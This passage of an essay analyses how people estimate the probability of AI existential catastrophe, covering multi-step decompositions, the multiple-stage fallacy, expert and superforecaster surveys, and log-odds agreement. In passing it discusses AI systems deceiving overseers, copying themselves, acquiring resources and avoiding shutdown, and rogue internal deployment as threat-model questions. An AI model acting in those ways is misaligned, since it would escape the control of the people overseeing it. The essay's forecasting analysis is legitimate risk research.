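Carlsmith's overall 5% is a poor starting probability for someone who then wants to count evidence about training. His 40% for the third step already allows for the possibility that developers can remove most power-seeking by training against it, so lowering the 5% because developers use RLHF would count RLHF twice.

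The way a question is split can also affect the answer. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the premises, and their overall figure was 1%. In additional questions, the same project's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, not counting any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. This estimate runs to 2200 rather than 2070, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it if most of the danger comes soon after AGI.

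### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with four ways humanity might avoid destruction. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, and in the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of each story's chance of failing if the ones before it have failed. The table gives the corresponding chances of success.

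| Invented character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

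They also mix up two relative claims. Their preprint gives the strong optimist a chance of survival 6,561 times as high as the pessimist's. The factor of 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction, 65.61% and 0.01%. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, so the optimist's is only about three times as high. (There is a smaller slip in another example. If each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the risk is between 32% and 81%, where the preprint has 24% and 81%.)

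Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, to bring the risk down to 5%. That arithmetic is right, but it only shows which combinations of beliefs are consistent. The conclusion depends on their argument that no story deserves a very high probability.

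The argument about oversight depends on the long period it covers. A 0.1% risk each year adds up to 95% over 3,000 years. If the yearly risk halved every century, however, the total would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues don't expect the risk to fall so smoothly, because new capabilities will keep appearing before safety methods catch up. Someone could accept all of this and still be optimistic about the next fifty years.

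### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any outcome look improbable. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of passing each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

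The blogger Bentham's Bulldog faced this charge over an estimate of 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, with no end date. It appeared in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody builds such AI, 70% that ordinary training aligns it (gives it acceptable aims), 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut it down after near misses, and 20% that it could not overpower humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

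0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the 2.6% estimate has all three problems Yudkowsky warns about. Yudkowsky says that people don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and that they leave out other routes to the same outcome. He also says that they prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a lower total.

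Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and replied that each stage was explicitly conditioned on the failure of the earlier ones. That is the right way to set up the calculation, and it differs from Trump's case, where passing three stages would have made the rest very likely. Harms answers that a number labelled as conditional can still be wrong.

An example with a shared cause shows how large the error could be. Suppose aligning AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each work 95% of the time, and if it is hard, each works 45% of the time. Each then has a 70% chance of working before either is tried. If ordinary training fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 92%, and the chance that better methods work falls to 49%. Using 49% instead of 70% for that stage raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. The blogger could reply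 that 70% already took the failure of ordinary training into account. The arithmetic doesn't rule that out, but it would mean that better methods had more than a 70% chance of working before ordinary training failed.

The routes to disaster that the 2.6% leaves out matter more here. Harms lists people using AI to commit mass murder, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and gradual loss of human power through competition. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put misuse at 8%, about three times the total for misaligned AI. So 2.6% reasonably describes the chance of one kind of disaster, but it is misleading as the overall chance that AI ends in disaster.

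The same fallacy can also make the risk look too high. For humanity to avoid catastrophe, developers might have to find a safety method that works, all use it, keep it working as AI improves, prevent theft of the technology and prevent misuse. A person who gives each step an 80% chance gets a 33% chance of safety and a 67% risk. If the same person instead listed five steps to catastrophe and gave each an 80% chance, the risk would be 33%.

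| Number of steps, each at 80% | Risk if catastrophe needs every step | Risk if safety needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% |

Harms gives an extreme version of the right-hand column, in which surviving a century of superintelligent AI means surviving each year of it. A vague 99% chance of surviving each year leaves a 63% chance of doom. The result depends on which outcome requires every step to turn out a certain way, not on whether the wording is gloomy or cheerful. *AI Survival Stories* has a hopeful title and focuses on survival, but in its calculation, as in Bentham's Bulldog's, catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's risk.

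Carlsmith tried to guard against these effects by restating his argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%) and by writing positive versions. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the new numbers to match the old ones and admits he was used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things must all happen. A better check would be to give the two kinds of chain in the table to different people. If one group's chance of catastrophe and the other's chance of safety added up to far less than 100%, the format would be strongly influencing the estimates.

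### Counting possible goals

Some pessimists argue that very few of the goals an AI might have include people's wellbeing, so an AI is unlikely to end up with one that does. In a passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these goals would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent system.

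The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every entry on a list of possible goals when there is no reason to prefer one. The result depends on how the list is divided, even if nothing about AI changes. With two entries, "cares about people" and "doesn't", a good goal has a 50% chance. Dividing the second entry into hostility and indifference lowers that to 33%, and dividing it into 999 specific goals lowers it to 0.1%.

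Bertrand's paradox is a geometrical version of this problem. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. That probability depends on how the chord is chosen. It is one third if the chord joins two random points on the edge, one half if its distance from the centre is chosen at random along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is chosen at random from anywhere inside the circle.

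Defenders of the counting argument reply that the choice of counting method matters less for AI goals than for chords. They say almost any natural method makes friendly goals rare unless someone builds in a preference for them. One such method weights each goal by its simplicity, so that a goal needing n bits to specify gets a weight of about 1 in 2ⁿ. A friendly goal that takes 20 bits has a chance of about 1 in a million, and one that takes 40 bits about 1 in a trillion. The probability depends on the language used to specify the goals, but it is small in most languages.

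That seems right for an AI whose goals are picked at random, but developers don't build AI that way. Most possible sets of genes for an animal as clever as a mouse might well produce no legs, yet natural selection has produced legs again and again. Training selects in a similar way. The chance of guessing the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but developers can train a network to answer that many correctly. Such training raises the log odds of a behaviour by hundreds of bits, so a deficit of 20 or 40 bits is small by comparison.

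The more careful defenders accept this and treat the count as a starting point that training then changes, perhaps enormously. The remaining dispute is whether training changes an AI's goals or only the behaviour that developers can test. The barn example is about goals that training cannot separate, because they all produce the same painted barn. Claiming that most of those remaining goals are dangerous requires another count, and the result again depends on how the possibilities are divided. The argument gives a reason not to assume friendliness without evidence, but it is hard to see how it could support any particular percentage.

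### Surveys and forecasters

Someone who doesn't want to construct a starting probability can borrow other people's estimates, but may not know how those were made. In the most widely cited survey, from 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date. According to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 1,321 answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. In odds, the mean is almost four times the median, so the figure given for what AI researchers think depends on which average a person quotes.

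The starting probability also depends on who answers. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. These people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their version of the question included the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

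The format of a question can affect the answer even more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The second answer is 750,000 times smaller, a difference of nearly 20 bits. Because the format and the examples changed together, it isn't clear which had the larger effect. Most of these people probably had no settled number. Experts' answers may be steadier, but we can't assume that format and examples don't affect them too.

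The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, required more effort from its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win rewards for accuracy and persuasion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

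Even these estimates were not independent of earlier ones. The background material on AI risk listed seven previous figures, four of which were 5%, and one participant later reported that some others had modeled their forecasts on Carlsmith's but used their own numbers. The experts also included many more people with links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. If several sources give estimates near 5%, their agreement may come partly from copying.

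Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, shorter-term ones that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
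| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The same rapid progress lies behind all four results, so they are more like one or two independent tests, and it would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They are also tests of how fast AI improves, and a person can be wrong about that but right that powerful AI will be safe.

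Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks. So the record is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow AI progress, and to raise any risk estimate that relied on them, but it doesn't show that either group's probability of extinction should be the starting point.

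### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate above assumes that some argument or method is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for dropping that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula multiplies these two chances, which gives one in a million. The total risk is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

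One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculation. Robins's multiplication of probabilities was a calculation error, and missing a route to catastrophe is an error in the model.

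A 10% chance that an argument about AI risk has a serious flaw seems modest. The table uses that figure, along with a 20% risk if the argument fails.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

The correction barely affects the middle of the range but changes both ends a great deal. The strong optimist's 0.01% becomes 200 times as large. The pessimist's 99% falls to 91%, which cuts the odds of catastrophe from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Someone who wants to stay at either extreme needs a nearly flawless argument, or other arguments with different weaknesses that reach the same answer. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being flawed have a 1% chance of both being flawed, but arguments about AI risk tend to share assumptions.

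The 20% in this example is the risk that a person would assign after giving up the argument they trusted most, so it has to come from another reference class, another decomposition or somebody else's forecast. If it were 2%, the optimist's overall risk would be about 0.2%, and if it were 60%, about 6%.

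## Can people who disagree about the total risk agree about each step?

The methods for choosing a starting probability leave people far apart, but people might still agree about smaller things, such as how much a new safety method improves the odds. If so, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% could decide together which research to support without settling the total risk.

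This idea attracted attention in April 2022. Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI, and that people still working on the problem should value their work by how much it added to the log odds of survival. When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it only takes it from 0% to 0% after rounding, which is discouraging. In log odds, the doubling adds about one bit whether the chance starts at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. (Whether bits are the right thing to value is a separate question from whether people can agree on how many a piece of work adds.)

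Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that he disagreed with most of the essay's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure. He expected people with very different views to agree more easily that something reduced doom by one bit than that it reduced doom by 50%.

### Christiano's example

In a hypothetical example from Christiano, he puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of what an AI model knows about the world, a problem both men consider very important. That success might lower Christiano's estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

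| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% to 10% | 99% to 98% |
| Fall in the risk, as a share of the old risk | 50% | 1% |
| Rise in the chance of survival, as a share of the old chance | 12.5% | 100% |
| Odds of catastrophe before | 1 to 4 | 99 to 1 |
| Odds of catastrophe after | 1 to 9 | 49 to 1 |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 2.25 | 2.02 |
| Bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |

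If they compare the proportional fall in risk, Christiano's estimate seems to change 50 times as much as Yudkowsky's, but if they compare the proportional rise in the chance of survival, Yudkowsky's seems to change eight times as much as Christiano's. If they compare odds, both estimates change by nearly the same amount, about one bit (a factor of two).

Christiano concluded that how much the work helps and how doomed we are anyway are separate issues, and that the real disagreement is mostly about the second. His example shows that this is possible, but not that it is true, because he made up both people's reactions. Another participant in the discussion asked whether the measure had ever helped in an actual conversation.

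### The combination lock

A commenter in the same discussion compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine tenths of the combinations, which gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. Someone who thinks there are three dials still needs about 6.6 bits, and someone who thinks there are ten needs about 29.9. They disagree about whether the lock will ever open but agree on how much they learned from the first digit.

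The bits here measure changes in probability rather than odds. The two are almost the same when the chance of success is small, but they differ more for an optimist, who starts with a higher chance. On a two-dial lock, learning the first digit raises the chance that a guess is right from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the probability by 10 and the odds by 11. On a one-dial lock, it raises the chance from 10% to 100%, which also multiplies the probability by 10 but makes the odds infinite.

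The commenter applied this to RLHF. Optimists and pessimists might agree that RLHF helps with part of the problem, because developers no longer have to write a formula by hand for what they want an AI to do. A pessimist can accept that and still expect a catastrophe, since an AI might exploit flaws in people's ratings or learn a different goal from the one its developers intended.

But some pessimists don't accept it. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF doesn't solve the problem because people can't give good enough feedback fast enough. The essay is about an unrestricted conflict between AIs, and its author would presumably not credit RLHF with 3.32 bits, or with any. Another analogy from the 2022 discussion has the same limitation. Survivors of a plane crash who are swimming to shore can agree on how far they have come, even if they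 disagree about how far remains, but only because they all know the shore is to the west.

### The threshold model

Christiano also described a model in which the agreement would be exact. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of research, Q, is above some threshold T. Nobody knows how good the research will be, so Q has a probability distribution. Christiano assumed a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If its mean is m and its scale, a measure of spread, is s, then

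P(success) = P(Q > T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

Dividing this by the probability of failure gives odds of e^((m − T)/s), so

log odds of success = (m − T) / s

These are natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. Work that raises m by d adds d/s to the log odds, wherever the threshold is. If s is 10 points, raising the mean by 7 points adds 0.7, or about one bit. This raises the estimated chance of success from 50% to 67% for someone who thinks the threshold is at the old mean, and from 1% to 2% for someone who thinks it is 46 points higher.

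To agree about each step, both people have to use the same s. A pessimist may think the threshold is far away, or may be surer how good the research will be, which means a smaller s. If the pessimist's s is 5 rather than 10, the same 7 points are worth two bits instead of one.

The result also depends on the distribution being logistic. The table uses a normal distribution and assumes that new work raises the mean by half a standard deviation. With a logistic distribution of the same standard deviation, that shift would multiply the odds by about 2.5 in every row.

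| Standard deviations from old mean up to threshold | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

With a normal distribution, then, the pessimist should credit the work with more bits than the optimist does, but with very heavy tails the pessimist should credit it with fewer. Under a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme results are fairly common, raising the centre by half a unit (with a scale of one unit) multiplies the odds by 1.8 if the threshold is at the old centre, but by only 1.05 if it is ten units above. That may be close to the view of someone who thinks only a freak breakthrough could save us, and so sees little value in steady progress. We have no good way to tell which distribution fits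 alignment research, especially in the tails.

### How background beliefs change the ratio

A more general difficulty arises when people are unsure what kind of problem they face. Suppose two people agree that no present method can work if alignment is intractable, and that if alignment is tractable, a new method raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by nine.

| Chance that the problem is intractable | Total chance of success before | Total chance of success after | Factor by which the odds rise | Bits |
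|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 45% | 81% | 5.2 | 2.4 |

They agree completely about the method but not about how much it improves the overall odds. If h is the chance that the problem is tractable, and the chance of success in that case rises from a to b, the factor is

(b / a) × (1 − ha) / (1 − hb)

In this example, the factor is close to 1.8 when h is near zero and rises to 9 when h is 1. For the pessimist, even a method certain to work on a tractable problem would raise the total chance of success to only 10%, multiplying the original odds by 2.1.

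This difficulty doesn't arise with the lock, because learning one digit makes a correct guess ten times as likely however many dials there are. Alignment research would be like that only if it helped by the same factor in every case a person considers possible.

The two people come closer to agreeing if the breakthrough is also evidence that the problem is tractable, as Christiano supposed in his example. Suppose the breakthrough was three times as likely if the problem is tractable as if it is not. The pessimist's probability that the problem is tractable then rises from 10% to 25%, and the optimist's from 90% to 96%. Their total chances of success become 22.5% and 87%, so their odds of success rise by factors of 5.5 and 8.0.

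The same thing happens with evidence about a broad hypothesis such as "there will be a catastrophe". Suppose two people each put the risk at 20%. One thinks nine tenths of it comes from misaligned AI and the rest from misuse, and the other thinks the reverse. A study then finds that models rarely deceive their overseers. Both think this result had an 80% chance of appearing if the outcome will be good, a 20% chance if misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance if misuse will.

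| | Mostly worried about misalignment | Mostly worried about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the result if there will be a catastrophe | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74% |
| Likelihood ratio for a good outcome | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Risk afterwards | 7.5% | 18.8% |

These people start with the same P(doom) and agree about how well the evidence fits each specific outcome, but they end up with quite different estimates. They would do better to state a separate ratio for each kind of catastrophe and let each person combine the ratios using their own weights.

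Agreement also depends on how the steps combine. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), whose author was unsure whether the idea was useful, points out that when a small extinction probability is the product of several probabilities, its log odds roughly equal the sum of their logarithms. If catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail and the total risk is small, halving any one safeguard's chance of failure therefore lowers the log odds by about one bit. The reduction is about one bit for the moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories*, whose risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%, but nearly two bits for the pessimist, whose risk would fall from 65.6% to 32.8%.

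### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts that can be used to test Christiano's hope. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament.

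The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks they also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

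The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log odds, the gap shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of policy responses to AI.

People who apply the same likelihood ratio stay just as far apart in log odds, so this lack of convergence doesn't refute Christiano. A better test is whether the groups would change their odds by the same factor after learning the same thing.

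The study collected the forecasts needed for that. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would happen or not by 2030. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the implied risk if it did not. The table gives the median risks with and without each event. Each factor is the odds of catastrophe if the event happens divided by the odds if it doesn't.

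| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if not, risk if so | Factor | Sceptics: risk if not, risk if so | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 20.7%, 30% | 1.6 | 0.10%, 0.21% | 2.1 |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 25.8%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.11%, 0.05% | 0.45 |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 18.9%, 40% | 2.9 | 0.12%, 0.20% | 1.7 |
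| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 22.8%, 25% | 1.1 | 0.10%, 1.0% | 10 |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 23.8%, 2% | 0.07 | 0.10%, 0.10% | 1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 32.4%, 6% | 0.13 | 0.10%, 0.10% | 1 |

Christiano's hope holds up fairly well in the first three rows. The groups' estimates of the total risk differ about 200-fold, but their factors in these rows are within one bit of each other. In the last three rows, the groups disagree about the step by three or four bits. These numbers are rough, because they combine medians from small groups and most come from ten-minute forecasts. For example, one question was about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened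 was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. The first is above the group's estimate of the risk if it didn't happen, and the second is below.

### Where the groups disagreed about a step

Participants estimated the chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. The probabilities behind the two factors come from treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs.

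| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding if a catastrophe is coming | 27% | 9% |
| Chance of the finding if no catastrophe is coming | 24% | 1% |

So the two groups disagree most about whether AI would have these abilities in a world that turns out fine. The concerned group thinks it could well have them, so they would learn little from the finding. The sceptics would be very surprised by it. One concerned participant said such a finding would be slightly reassuring because it would mean testers were doing their job well, while others thought it meant dangerous AI was coming sooner. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents used inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". This is related to the question but doesn't settle it.

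Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless found this question the most likely to narrow the disagreement. They illustrate it with a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.20% and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. If testers find the abilities, these two would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, further apart than before. If testers don't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%. If the chance of the finding is set at 22%, a compromise between their forecasts, the expected gap is 21.7 percentage points, only one point less than at the start. On the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms, the reduction is about 5%. Most of it would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if testers don't find the abilities.

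Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an event would raise or lower the risk. One longer-term question asked about "transformative" growth, meaning a year by 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Both groups were split on this question. In total, ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

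The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to at least 5%, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would be 1%. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think so differently that there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

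Misunderstanding is probably not the main cause, since members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives unfamiliarity with AI safety a larger role in the disagreement. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers clustered into two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who had not heard of basic AI safety ideas were more likely to think of AI as a tool. But the links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar things such as resources and self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may also arise because people who already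 worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

Field also asked participants to read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages had a clear effect on their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had 80 hours and hardly changed their views either.

The survey asked about some of the steps separately, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, averaging 3.7 and 3.4 respectively. They differed much more on whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.3 and academics 2.9. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so their averages are imprecise.

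### Changing the outcome and the deadline

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were much closer on some other questions about AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 7.7 bits |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 bits |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 bits |
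| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 bits |

The very bad outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise the longer period, but widening the range of outcomes narrowed the gap more, by five bits compared with two. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about whether it would kill nearly everyone, and how soon. Many sceptics thought that killing every human would be very difficult even for an AI that had killed a great many.

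Part of the closer agreement may be coincidence, since two groups can arrive at similar totals while expecting very different futures. The concerned group put nearly all its probability before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% for the following century and 20% for the remaining 800 years or so. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%, because medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole.)

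The concerned participants and the sceptics agreed about one important step. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median sceptic gave 90%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

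### Conditional trees

Perhaps the collaboration asked the wrong questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the institute had also been developing to find better ones. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for an event that would substantially change that probability. The event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee could then suppose that it had happened and name another event that would matter in that case, building up a tree of conditional probabilities. The researchers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions.

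A question's score is how much a person would expect to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The question of whether the event will happen scores about 5%. In the adversarial collaboration, the median score of each person's highest-scoring question was 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

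An event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if they think it almost certainly won't happen. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one.

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

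| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of rights such as voting or free movement | 3.6% |
| Deep learning earns a given level of revenue | 1.7% |
| Best-scoring popular question, about success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.3% |

Popular questions may do little to reduce uncertainty about extinction because people choose them for being interesting in themselves. But even the best new question leaves about 94% of that uncertainty, so better questions alone would not have led the groups in the adversarial collaboration to agree.

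McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence of the same division between the groups. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also gave weight to questions about whether AI had been successfully aligned. All the experts were highly concerned and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already being worried.

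## How much does training on human text shift the odds?

A common reason for optimism about AI is that language models learn from human text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains in detail why this might matter. To predict text well, it argues, a model has to learn human concepts, including moral ones such as honesty and cruelty. Later training selects one of the many kinds of character in the text and makes the model behave like it. On this account, developers can reach a humanlike, decent character more easily than if the model had learned only from games or simulated worlds.

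Each step makes a different comparison, and the evidence for some steps would be almost as likely even if the outcome were going to be bad.

| Step | Compared with | Probability of the evidence if the outcome will be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn human concepts | A capable AI that misunderstands people | Almost as high as if it will be good, since an AI needs to understand people to outwit them |
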